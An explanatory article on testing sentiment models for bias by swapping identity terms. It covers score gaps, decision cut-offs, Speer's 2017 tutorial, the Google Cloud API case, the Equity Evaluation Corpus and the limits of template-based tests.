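# Testing sentiment models for bias: identity-term tests and acceptable bias thresholds

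## What an identity-term test measures

A sentiment model is a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, with a score or a label. Companies run such models on customer messages and product reviews, and researchers run them on political discussions and patients' accounts of their moods. The output should depend on the opinion the text expresses, but in many models it also depends on whom the text mentions. A sentence about a gay man, for example, may score lower than the same sentence about a straight one. An identity-term test is a check for this fault. An identity term is a word or name that marks a person as belonging to a group, such as "Muslim", "deaf" or "Lakisha". The tester swaps one identity term for another, leaves every other word unchanged and compares the model's outputs.

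### Scores, labels and opinions

Commercial services return their results in different forms. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* describes a score between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive), so a score of −0.9 marks a text as strongly negative. A Microsoft service gives each text a confidence figure between 0 and 1 for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and applies the label with the highest figure. A confidence of 0.9 for "negative" means only that the model assigns that label a high probability, and a mild complaint can receive it as easily as a furious one. A user of the forum of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, ran "I am gay." through a ready-made sentiment tool and got the label "negative" with a confidence of 0.99. The tool's output calls that figure a score, as does the title of the user's thread, *"I am gay." sentence is classified as NEGATIVE with score 0.99*.

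*Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis* (Ungless, Ross and Belle, 2023) compares the two main ways to build a sentiment model. A lexicon-based tool looks words up in a dictionary of positive and negative terms and combines their values by rules. Anyone can inspect the dictionary for bias. In SentiStrength's dictionary, for example, "gay" and "queer" both have negative values. A machine-learning tool learns from example texts, usually labelled by people, and what it learns about "gay" is spread across a great many numerical parameters. Nobody can read this directly from the parameters, so a tester has to give the model test sentences and examine its outputs.

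Whether a score is a fault depends on how sentiment is defined. Google Cloud defines it as the writer's attitude. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), similarly defines it as the emotional tone the writer intended, not a summary of popular opinion. A group's name may often appear in hateful or violent texts, but on this definition that is irrelevant, because it is not evidence of the attitude of the person who wrote the text being scored. Identity-term tests concern sentences like "My deaf colleague returned the headphones", which mention a group without expressing an opinion of it. A low score is correct for "Deaf people are a nuisance in shops" because the writer does express a negative opinion of the group.

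Sentiment scores do harm when they are too high as well as when they are too low. Ungless and colleagues give the example of a clinic that uses sentiment scores to decide which patients need further treatment. If the words a patient uses for their own identity raise the score, the patient seems to be doing better than they are and may be given lower priority.

### The score gap and two kinds of threshold

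Take a phone maker that runs a sentiment model over its mail. One customer writes "My Muslim neighbour has this phone and it works well", another "My Christian neighbour has this phone and it works well". Two texts that differ only in the identity term are a counterfactual pair. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the model gives the first message 0.12 and the second 0.24. The difference is the score gap:

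score gap = s("… Muslim …") − s("… Christian …") = 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12

where s is the model's score for a text. A single pair may be a fluke, so testers run many, and "score gap" also stands for the average of the differences.

Suppose the company thanks every customer whose message scores above 0.15 and asks the rest what went wrong. Its decision cut-off, the score at which the label or the resulting action changes, is then 0.15. The customer with the Christian neighbour gets thanks, and the other is asked what went wrong. This is a label flip, a change of label that comes from the identity term alone. Google Cloud tells customers to choose their own cut-off. In its example, a customer first treats scores over 0.25 as clearly positive, then lowers the cut-off to 0.15 after looking at the results. At 0.25, both of the invented messages fall below the cut-off, so the flip disappears even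 though the gap between their scores is the same.

The bias threshold is the largest score gap, or the largest share of label flips, that a developer accepts in a model to be released. If the developer has set it at a gap of 0.05, the pair above exceeds it whatever the decision cut-off is. People call both the bias threshold and the cut-off "the threshold" (Google Cloud's documentation uses the word for the cut-off), and this can cause mistakes, because a model can do well by one and badly by the other. A pair with scores of 0.14 and 0.16 has a gap of 0.02, which is within the bias threshold, but its label flips at a cut-off of 0.15. A pair with scores of 0.70 and 0.82 has a gap of 0.12, which exceeds the bias threshold, but its label doesn't flip because both scores are above the cut-off.

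### How a model acquires a gap that nobody put there

A sentiment model can learn to score mentions of Muslims more negatively without anyone intending it. To show where this gap in scores comes from, Robyn Speer (2017) publicly built a small sentiment model in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, using standard parts and making the easiest choice at every step.

The first part is a set of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Speer used GloVe, a ready-made set computed from a crawl of the web, which has 300 numbers for each of about 1.9 million words. The second part is a sentiment lexicon, a well-known list by Hu and Liu of positive words ("ambitious", "humorous") and negative ones ("audacious", "comical").

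Speer then trained a classifier to tell the vectors of the positive words from those of the negative words, and held back a tenth of the list to check it. It got 95% of the held-back words right. Since every word in GloVe has a vector, the classifier can score words that the lexicon does not contain. The score of a word w is

score(w) = log P(positive | w) − log P(negative | w)

which is above zero when the classifier finds "positive" the likelier label. The score of a sentence is the plain average over its words. This works tolerably: "this example is pretty cool" gets 3.89, "this example is okay" 2.80 and "meh, this example sucks" −1.18.

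Speer then typed in sentences that express no opinion. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" 1.41, and with "Mexican" 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, "My name is Heather" 1.40, "My name is Yvette" 0.98 and "My name is Shaniqua" −0.47. The names are further apart than these scores, because the model averages the scores of all the words in a sentence. The "Emily" and "Shaniqua" sentences differ by 2.70 and share three of their four words, so the two names must differ by four times as much, about 10.8. That is roughly the difference in this model between "fragile" (−4.0) and "world-famous" (6.9).

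No step in the procedure looks like a decision about race. The classifier learned which regions of the vector space are pleasant, and because the vectors were learned from web text, some names were already closer to those regions than others. Speer had seen the same problem in an analysis of restaurant reviews, where the Mexican restaurants all scored lower for no good reason. In another version, Speer added 800 neutral words to the training data and the results hardly changed, so the missing "neutral" category was not the cause.

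To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 first names from four lists (typically white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim names in the United States) and computed an F-value, the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them. The F-value would be near 1 if there were no real difference between the groups. Speer then repeated the whole procedure with two other sets of word vectors.

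| Word vectors | Correct on held-back words | F-value across the name groups |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, from Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch, adjusted to reduce bias | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Vectors trained on news text did no better than those trained on the open web. The adjusted vectors cut the F-value by more than two thirds and raised accuracy, so Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between a fairer model and a better one. The figures support this for this model. But Numberbatch is Speer's own project, and its build process already used these name lists as a check, so the F-value of 3.8 may understate the bias for names outside the lists. A small difference between the groups also remained, and Speer does not call the problem solved. The results show more firmly that a model can be accurate and still biased, since a developer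 who looked only at the 95% accuracy would have had no reason to suspect bias.

### Google's Cloud Natural Language API in 2017

Three months after the tutorial, the journalist Andrew Thompson found the same kind of gap in a commercial Google product. The Cloud Natural Language API, which Google had opened for public testing in July 2016, gives other companies sentiment scores for texts they submit. Thompson had noticed odd results while using it for a project, so he tried some simple statements. In Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), he reported that "I'm Christian" scored as positive and "I'm a Sikh" as more positive still, while "I'm a Jew" scored as slightly negative. Statements about being homosexual or being a gay black woman also scored as negative, while one about being a dog scored as neutral.

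Other outlets published slightly different scores for similar sentences. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gives 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) also gives −0.4 for "I'm homosexual", but 0.1 for "I'm straight". Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) agrees on the 0.1 and gives −0.5 for "I'm a homosexual". Thompson's article does not discuss "I'm straight", so it does not resolve the difference between 0 and 0.1. Quite possibly both are right, since Mashable reported that some scores changed shortly after Thompson's article appeared: "I'm black" went from −0.1 to 0.0, and "I'm a jew" from −0.1 to −0.2. A hosted model can change between tests, which is a good reason to record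 the date and version with every result. The disagreement matters little here, because the straight sentence scores 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the homosexual one in all three reports, on a scale only 2 wide.

A Google spokesperson promptly apologised, telling Motherboard that the company works to keep bias out of the API but "we don't always get it right", and promised to "correct this specific case" and to build more inclusive algorithms in general. Google would not explain how it had trained the model. Thompson's guess about "Jew" is that hate sites favour that word while news sites tend to write "Jewish", so a model trained on web text encounters the noun in hostile text. This is conjecture, but Speer had shown the same mechanism.

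Thompson's test was rough. He tried only a handful of sentences, some with "a" before the identity term and some without, so a developer can't use his results to estimate how large the gap would be in ordinary customer mail, but they were enough to show that the fault existed. He also found that people's names and genders were reliably neutral in Google's API, so a tester who had used only Speer's names would have found nothing wrong with it.

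The promised correction seems to have covered only specific words. Eddie Ungless and colleagues later tested Google's model and five other tools on 29,472 sentences, built from 30 identity terms and sentence patterns from an earlier test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Ungless credits a Vice article with the idea in *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023). In Google's model, "gay", "straight" and "queer" no longer changed the score, but less common terms still did. Ungless and colleagues infer that someone had told the system to ignore a fixed list of words, which they call superficial debiasing. They have no inside knowledge of the system, but it is hard to explain otherwise why scores stay exactly the same for common terms and vary for rare ones. They also see a drawback in ignoring the word "queer", because it can help a model recognize that "sickening" is high praise among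 some Black and Latinx queer speakers.

### The same fault in later models

Google was working to fix its model, but many developers download a free classifier instead. One of the most popular is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained further to label sentences as positive or negative. When Liberman looked at it in September 2023, it had been downloaded 3.7 million times in the previous month. He tried it on suggestions to go out for various kinds of food. It labeled the suggestions for Cantonese, Tunisian and Polish food "negative", each with a confidence above 0.96, while a reader who tried Indian food got "positive" at 0.86. Liberman judged that the problem had not improved much since Speer's tutorial.

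Some of this is unreliability. Barbecue did as badly as Polish food, and "Let's go eat babies" came out positive at 0.97. The model has only two labels, so it must classify a neutral sentence as positive or negative, and it often does so with high confidence. Whatever the cause, a wrong negative label can still hurt the people it concerns. The model's own description page, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives a cleaner example. "This film was filmed in France" has a 0.89 probability of being positive, but replacing "France" with "Afghanistan" lowers it to 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.5, changing only the country flips the label. The page urges users to probe the model on their own material before relying on it, and Microsoft repeats the finding in its catalogue entry for the same model.

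General language models, which users instruct in ordinary words, now do much of the work of sentiment analysis. Since September 2024, Google Cloud customers who want a sentiment model fitted to their own data have had to use Gemini, Google's general model. Microsoft will retire its dedicated sentiment service in March 2029 and already directs new projects to the general models on its Foundry platform. The newer models also show gaps in their ratings. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English.

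## Choosing the groups, the terms and the behaviour to require

A gap between two scores is a fault only if the scores should have been the same, and a tester should decide whether they should be before seeing any results. Anyone who sees the gaps first can usually think of a reason why the large ones are harmless. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, define bias as any difference in a model's output caused by the identity mentioned in the text. They leave users to decide, term by term, which differences are harmful in their own application. This definition suits a general-purpose test set like theirs, but a developer who has to pass or fail a particular model needs to write that decision down.

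For the phone maker, whose reply to each customer depends on the score, part of the requirement might read:

> When a message mentions someone's religion, age or disability without expressing an opinion of it, the score must not depend on which term from our list the writer used. If the term lowered the score, a satisfied customer would get the letter meant for dissatisfied ones.

This fixes the groups, the terms, the behaviour and the harm. How large a gap the company will tolerate is a separate decision.

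The requirement should specify the harm, because the same gap in scores hurts different people in different uses. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) describes this for filters that score comments for abuse. If the filter deletes comments automatically, a biased score silences people who write about disability. If moderators read comments in order of score, the bias affects who has to wait. If the software asks writers to reconsider their wording, the request may insult them. Bias can also harm people who haven't written anything. An automated opinion poll could report too much hostility to Medicare because the texts about it mention old age, as *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) points out.

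### How a text reveals a group

An explicit term such as "Muslim" or "deaf" is the clearest way to show which group a text mentions, and it works for groups that nothing else in a short message would reveal. But most groups have several terms, and a model may treat these terms differently. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore collected 56 phrases for people with disabilities. They used the guidelines of three American organisations to sort the phrases into recommended ones ("a blind person") and non-recommended ones ("a sight-deficient person").

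First names can suggest gender, race or ethnic origin, but they can't show that someone is deaf or gay. They also hint at age and social class, so a difference in scores between "Emily" and "Lakisha" may not be due to race alone. Names can't replace explicit terms either, as the 2017 case of Google's API showed. Famous names are a bad choice because a tester can't tell whether the model is reacting to a group or to one person's reputation. For example, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, report sentiment scores of −0.10 for "I hate Katy Perry" and −0.60 for "I hate Rihanna", a difference that could come from the singers' press coverage.

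Kinship words are useful for testing gender bias because "my sister" and "my brother" are both ordinary in customer mail. "Grandmother" also indicates age. "My husband" indicates sexual orientation only if the text also reveals the writer's gender, so a tester comparing orientations has to include both, as in "My husband and I are both dads".

Words that people merely associate with a group give a weaker signal. Díaz and colleagues used word vectors to find "older" and "younger" counterparts of 500 common adjectives. For example, subtracting "young" from "stubborn" and adding "old" gave "obstinate", while subtracting "old" and adding "young" gave "courageous". Across 15 sentiment tools, sentences with the "older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely to score positive as sentences with a control adjective, and sentences with the "younger" adjectives were 1.09 times as likely. This is poor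 evidence of a fault in the tools, because "courageous" is a compliment and should score higher than "stubborn". The bias is in the word vectors, which associate the compliment with youth.

### Testing for the author's group

All these signals concern the people a text mentions. A model can also score a text wrongly because of how its author writes, and swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" won't reveal that. In *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis* (2019), Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa looked for a word-level test for this bias. They started from the finding that people writing in a second language prefer cognates, words that resemble words in their own language. For example, a French speaker is more likely to write "fatigue", and a German speaker is more likely to write "weariness".

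One study paired 292 English nouns of French origin with synonyms, such as "deficit" with "shortage". Both words in each pair went into the sentence "Talking about … made me feel …", once with each of 40 emotion words, which made 23,360 sentences. Of the four dictionary-based sentiment tools tested, SentimentR showed a difference for 133 of the 292 pairs, while TextBlob's polarity score differed for only 19. SentimentR also showed a difference for 6 of the 32 Spanish pairs. No tool showed a difference for the 45 Italian pairs, but only because none of the words was in any of the dictionaries. This result is no evidence about how the tools treat Italian writers, whose other words may well be in the dictionaries.

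The study shows that choosing between near-synonyms can change a score even when the writer means the same thing. It is less convincing as a measure of discrimination against French speakers, because no French speaker wrote the test sentences and native English speakers write "deficit" too. Zhiltsova and colleagues checked that the French cognates occur in Reddit posts by French speakers, but they left out all other features of second-language English, such as grammar, spelling and idiom. Some synonyms also differ in tone. The researchers repaired the dictionaries by giving each cognate its partner's score. This removed the gaps in sentences about anger, fear and sadness, but would also erase any real difference in tone.

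A more realistic test compares whole messages that express the same opinion in two varieties of English, as researchers have done with African American English. Because many words change at once, this test can reveal a gap but not which words cause it. The written requirement should therefore list authors separately from the people mentioned, and include separate test texts for authors.

### When the scores should differ

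In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) call pairs of sentences that look alike but should not get the same output "asymmetric counterfactuals". Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The first uses a group's name as an insult and the second doesn't, so a sentiment model should score the first lower. Likewise, a writer who calls a neighbour by a slur expresses contempt, and the score should reflect it.

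Some words fall between slurs and neutral terms because their force depends on the speaker. Older bloggers in Díaz and colleagues' material write "Go gray!" as encouragement, and "queer" can be a slur or a plain self-description. Testers therefore have to judge these words sentence by sentence.

Sentences about discrimination are harder because their meaning depends on how people treat the group, so changing the group changes what the writer is saying. One of the blog sentences reads "It's starting to be a trend to lay off older workers". If "older" becomes "younger", the sentence reports a different event, which the writer may feel differently about. "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult, although "smart" is praise, because it relies on a prejudice about women. Changing "woman" to "man" removes the usual basis for the insult.

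Comparisons are the clearest case where changing a name should change the score. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" differ only in the name, but the name expresses the whole opinion, so their scores should be far apart, as Prabhakaran and colleagues note.

If sentiment means the writer's attitude, these cases suggest a rule. A pair belongs under "must not change" if a careful reader would ascribe the same opinion, equally strongly held, to the writer of either text. Otherwise it belongs under "may change". The phone maker could apply it like this:

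| Pair | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My [Muslim / Christian] neighbour likes this phone" | Must not change | The praise comes from "likes" |
| "Even my [grandmother / grandfather] can use it" | Must not change | Both words make the same point about ease of use |
| "Even my [grandmother / son] can use it" | May change | The point relies on an assumption about old people and phones |
| "Too quiet for my [hard-of-hearing / hearing] father" | May change | For a hearing father the fault is worse |

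The middle two rows contain the same sentence, so the tester has to sort pairs rather than sentences.

As a shortcut for toxicity classifiers, Garg and colleagues suggest requiring equal scores mainly on comments that people have judged harmless, because these usually stay harmless when the group named is changed, while an insult often becomes harmless. This is a good first filter for sentiment models, but used alone it might lead a tester to drop every negative sentence. "My Muslim neighbour's phone broke after a week" is negative, but its score should stay the same if "Muslim" is changed to "Christian".

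Someone has to judge the doubtful pairs. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, generated pairs automatically and asked crowdworkers whether a toxicity classifier should treat the two texts alike. The workers agreed for more than 75% of the pairs, so a tester who generates pairs by machine should expect to discard or reclassify some. The answer also depends on the task, since two biographies that differ only in gender may deserve equal treatment from an employer but not from a dating site. Fairness judgments also differ between demographic groups, according to *Whose Preferences?* (2024), which reuses some of these pairs. A panel drawn only from the developer's own staff is therefore a poor choice. The panel should at least include members of the groups on the list.

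The "may change" pairs should be tested too. A model that ignored every identity term and every name would pass all the "must not change" pairs, but would also give "he is like Hitler" the same score as "he is like Gandhi". In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward treating all groups identically. They ask developers to separate requirements that rest on facts from those that rest on values, and to state the values. For sentiment, developers can judge whether two texts express the same opinion largely on the facts, but their choice of which groups to protect, and from what, depends on values.

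*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that language models often default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Results improved across ten models when the models had to identify the relevant difference between the groups before deciding. People judging doubtful pairs could also identify the difference first.

### When praise does not raise the score

Equal scores on neutral sentences are not enough if the model stops responding to opinions once a group is mentioned. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) found this fault in a toxicity classifier trained on about 1.8 million online comments, even though its makers had already trained it to reduce bias against identity groups.

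The researchers took 100 adjectives at each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and wrote sentences such as "Muslims are wonderful". Inside the classifier, each sentence becomes a list of numbers. The average of 50 such lists gives a direction that stands for, say, "very positive remark about Muslims". They then took 1,000 random tweets and calculated whether a tiny step in that direction would raise each tweet's score for a label such as "toxic":

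sensitivity = tweets whose score would rise ÷ all tweets

They repeated this for 100 random selections of sentences and averaged the results. When the subject was just "They", the classifier's results were reasonable, with a sensitivity for the label "toxic" of 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the rest. With "Gay people", "Black people" or "Muslims" as the subject, sensitivity stayed high even for very positive adjectives. With "Disabled people", the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives.

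The measure counts how often a score would rise, not how far, so a high value doesn't mean that the classifier labels "Black people are wonderful" as toxic. The study also covers only one classifier and one sentence pattern, and it measures toxicity rather than sentiment. A sentiment model could still have the same fault, so a second clause can require praise to score clearly higher than abuse for every group on the list, by a similar margin for each. Nejadgholi and colleagues needed access to the model's internal numbers, but a customer of a hosted service can test this clause by submitting the same kind of sentences and comparing the scores.

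### Age and disability

Much of the early work on bias in language software dealt with gender and race. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives a rough count of 42 papers on gender, 35 on race, 33 on age, five on disability and three on religion.

For age, Díaz and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers, swapped in "young", "younger" or "youngest", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. Their headline finding is that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to score positive. That figure compares positive with neutral results. It strictly applies only to dictionary-based tools validated on material other than social media, because the statistical model allows the effect to vary by type of tool. For tools that learn from labelled texts, the same model gives a ratio of 1.66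 × 0.59, or about 0.98, which is practically no effect. Individually, only 4 of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to score the "young" version as positive.

Not all of the 121 sentences made fair pairs, either. "Old age is worth waiting for" makes little sense with "young", and some of the others are about discrimination. Part of the measured gap may be justified, but hardly all of it. In the combined results from several tools, a sentence that places an "old guy" a few feet from the tide line scored lower, although it expresses no opinion of him.

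Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit comments containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of their 56 disability phrases and recorded the change in score. In a toxicity model that scores text from 0 to 1, recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average and non-recommended ones by 0.057. The effects were larger for some disabilities. In a separate set of simple sentences, "I am a tall person" scored 0.03 for toxicity, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Results from Google's sentiment model were mixed, but many of the recommended phrases also lowered its scores. One likely cause is the topics that appear alongside these phrases in text. In a large set of online comments, those that mention mental illness also mention guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often.

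Later work confirmed the problem in more tools. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) introduced a corpus of 1,126 test sentences and found statistically significant bias in TextBlob, VADER, Google's API and DistilBERT. *Automated Ableism* (2023) applied the approach to four sentiment services and two toxicity tools. Given this evidence, a developer now needs a good reason to leave disability off the list of groups to test.

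### How many terms are enough

Smith and colleagues at Meta built HolisticBias, a list of 594 terms on 13 axes, such as religion, ability and nationality. They brainstormed terms, added related words by computer and then asked more than two dozen people, including experts and members of the groups concerned, to correct and extend the list. Combining the terms with 26 sentence patterns and a set of nouns such as "parent" and "grandmother" produces 459,758 sentences. Specific terms matter because a broad term can hide a bias against a smaller group within it. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) explains that a test with "Asian" can't reveal a bias against Japanese people.

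Even this list mostly takes one characteristic at a time. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that a few combinations such as "Black woman" do appear, but Smith and colleagues name pairs like "homeless and disabled" as work still to do. The numbers explain why. From 594 terms one can form

594 × 593 ÷ 2 = 176,121

pairs. Some are absurd, because they combine two terms from the same axis that exclude each other. But even one sentence per pair in each of the 26 patterns would come to almost 4.6 million sentences. Longer texts multiply the work again. In Lohia's example, "She is a Christian, who visits Church", a tester can change the gender, the religion or both, and has to change "Church" along with "Christian".

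A developer can shorten the list of groups and terms by starting from the product. A sample of the phone maker's real mail will show which groups customers mention and in what words. Frequency alone is a bad guide, though, because a model may do worst on the terms it has seen least. The word "gay" did not affect the scores from Google's model, but less common terms still did. The list should therefore also include groups for which a wrong score would do serious harm and groups for which earlier tests found faults. Each group needs at least one common and one rare term. Each axis also needs its default term, such as "hearing" beside "deaf", even though people seldom write it. This tendency to leave the default unstated is called markedness, and it can itself affect the score.

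If the phone maker chooses five axes with four terms each, it will have 20 terms. Combining terms from different axes gives 160 pairs (10 pairs of axes × 16 pairs of terms), few enough to test in full. If the company sells abroad, it will need new lists, since Smith and colleagues' terms are American English. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) relied on translations of selected sentences to cover other languages.

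The company should record which groups it left out and why, because Smith and colleagues are right that omitting a group amounts to treating bias against it as not worth measuring. It should also withhold a few terms from the people who train the model. Garg and colleagues withheld 12 of their 50 terms to check whether a repair also worked for words not covered in training.

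## Building the test sentences

A tester with a list of identity terms still needs sentences to put them in. The tester can write sentence frames by hand, take real messages and swap the terms in them, or have a language model write the sentences. For the phone maker, these sources might compare as follows:

| Source | Example | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | "My [Muslim / Christian] neighbour likes this phone" | Some hours of writing | Short, uniform sentences unlike real mail |
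| Real text with the term swapped | A long complaint about a battery, with "my deaf son" changed to "my hearing son" | Finding suitable messages and repairing them | The swapped text no longer makes sense |
| A language model | An invented review by a Sikh courier who navigates by phone | Reading the output and discarding bad pairs | Stereotypes, and pairs that differ in more than the term |

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

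A template is a sentence with a slot for the identity term. Templates are cheap, since 30 of them and 20 terms already make 600 sentences, and the tester knows in advance what opinion each one expresses. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used templates to build the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a free set of 8,640 English sentences for detecting gender and race bias. After several rounds of discussion they settled on eleven templates:

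| With an emotion word | Without an emotion word |
|---|---|
| [Person] feels [angry] | I saw [person] in the market |
| The situation makes [person] feel [angry] | I talked to [person] yesterday |
| I made [person] feel [angry] | [Person] goes to the school in our neighborhood |
| [Person] made me feel [angry] | [Person] has two children |
| [Person] found himself/herself in an [annoying] situation | |
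| [Person] told us all about the recent [annoying] events | |
| The conversation with [person] was [annoying] | |

The person slot takes 60 values. Forty are first names from a 2017 study by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, ten each for African American women (such as Lakisha), African American men (Darnell), European American women (Heather) and European American men (Ryan). The other twenty are noun phrases in pairs: she/he, this woman/this man, this girl/this boy, and "my" followed by sister/brother, daughter/son, wife/husband, girlfriend/boyfriend, mother/father, aunt/uncle or mom/dad. The emotion slot takes 20 values, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, which range from mild to strong ("annoyed", "furious"). This gives

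7 templates × 60 people × 20 emotion words = 8,400 sentences

4 templates × 60 people = 240 sentences

There are far fewer comparisons than sentences, because names have no natural partners. "My sister" pairs with "my brother", but nothing makes Adam rather than Frank the partner of Amanda. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore averaged the scores over whole groups of names. With the emotion word filled in, the templates make 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 different frames. Each frame gives eleven gender comparisons, ten between paired noun phrases and one between the average for the female names and the average for the male names:

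11 × 144 = 1,584 gender comparisons

For race, each of the 144 frames gives one comparison, between the average score for the 20 African American names and the average score for the 20 European American names. These comparisons omit noun phrases such as "my sister", which don't indicate a race.

To decide whether a system had a consistent gap, they used a paired t-test. It takes the difference d in each comparison and computes

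t = mean of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n)

where n is the number of comparisons. If t is far from zero, an average gap of that size would be rare in a system with no true gap. Researchers commonly call a result significant when it would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad had 219 systems to test for both gender and race, which makes 438 tests, and at the 5% level about 22 of them would look significant by chance alone. They therefore divided the level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), which gave 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

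Even at this strict level, a small gap can be significant with many comparisons. An average gap of about a tenth of the standard deviation is enough with 1,584 comparisons, but it has to be about a third with 144.

### Results for 219 systems

The systems were entries in a research competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1. Fifty teams had built systems that predict, from 0 to 1, how much anger, fear, joy or sadness the writer of a tweet feels, or how positive the writer's state of mind is. The teams also had to run their systems on a second file without being told where it came from, and learned only after the competition that it was a bias test. In the table, "women higher" means that the system gave significantly higher scores to the sentences about women.

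| Predicted | Systems | No significant gender gap | Women higher | Men higher | No significant race gap | African American names higher | European American names higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |

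Of the 36 sentiment systems, only 5 had no significant gender gap and 3 had no significant race gap. Of the 33 with a significant race gap, 29 scored European American names as more positive. Most systems also predicted less joy and more anger, fear and sadness for African American names.

The average gaps were small, at most 0.03 in the systems with a significant gap, although the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) converts an average gap of 3% to 0.12 points on a five-point review scale. A model would have this gap if it scored twelve in every hundred reviews that mention a minority group one point too low, or if it changed three in every hundred from the best score to the worst.

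A system without a significant gap was not necessarily better. The 12 anger systems without a significant gender gap scored the sentence about a woman higher in some pairs, by an average of 0.042, and lower in others, by an average of 0.043. In the anger systems with a significant gap, these averages were only 0.010 to 0.019. The 12 systems' scores changed more when the gender was swapped, but in both directions, so the differences cancelled out. The same happened with fear, joy and sadness, but not with sentiment, where the differences in the five systems without a significant gap (0.020 and 0.018) were about as large as in the others. Most of the systems without a significant gap were also poor at predicting emotion in tweets, the task they were built for.

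On the four templates without an emotion word, 31 of the 36 sentiment systems showed no significant gender gap. This is weak evidence that those systems are unbiased, because the templates give only 44 comparisons, and at the same strict level the average gap would have to be nearly two thirds of the standard deviation to be significant. The differences were slightly larger than in the whole corpus, probably because a gender word has more influence on the score when the sentence contains no emotion word.

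Race gaps were more common than gender gaps but smaller. For sentiment, a system's differences spanned at most 0.15 for race and up to 0.57 for gender. The design explains part of this contrast, because averaging over 20 names reduces the effect of an extreme score for any one name. Testers who care about individual customers should also check each name separately.

Most of the competitors combined word lists and sentence vectors with learning methods that were common in 2018, so the results in the table can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in a current model. The test sentences are still in use, and researchers have since learned more about their weaknesses.

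### When the wording decides the result

A gap in one template may disappear when the tester rewords it. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh reworded the corpus's seven emotion templates in 40 ways. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A small group of experts voted on whether each rewording kept the meaning. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify sentiment and ran a separate t-test on the gender pairs of each template.

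Thirteen of the 40 rewordings produced a different result from the original template. Nine lost a significant gap in favour of men, three gained one, and one changed to a gap in favour of women. The template about finding oneself in a situation was the least stable. Of its seven rewordings, three showed a significant gap in favour of men, one showed a significant gap in favour of women, and three showed no significant gap.

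The paper's title is harsher than this evidence supports. The other 27 rewordings did not change the verdict, and 12 of the 13 changes were between "significant" and "not significant", which a slight shift in the average can cause. The study also tested only one sentiment model. Still, its results are a good reason not to judge a model by a few templates. A tester can write three or four versions of each template and report how much the gap varies between them.

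Other critics object to the test sentences. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a review of sentiment research, warns that the templates may be too simplistic, so the biases they reveal are relatively easy to find and remove. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes the corpus as a stress test that doesn't reflect real demographics, because exactly half of its sentences are about women and half about men. The average gap measured on the corpus therefore doesn't estimate the gap in a company's mail.

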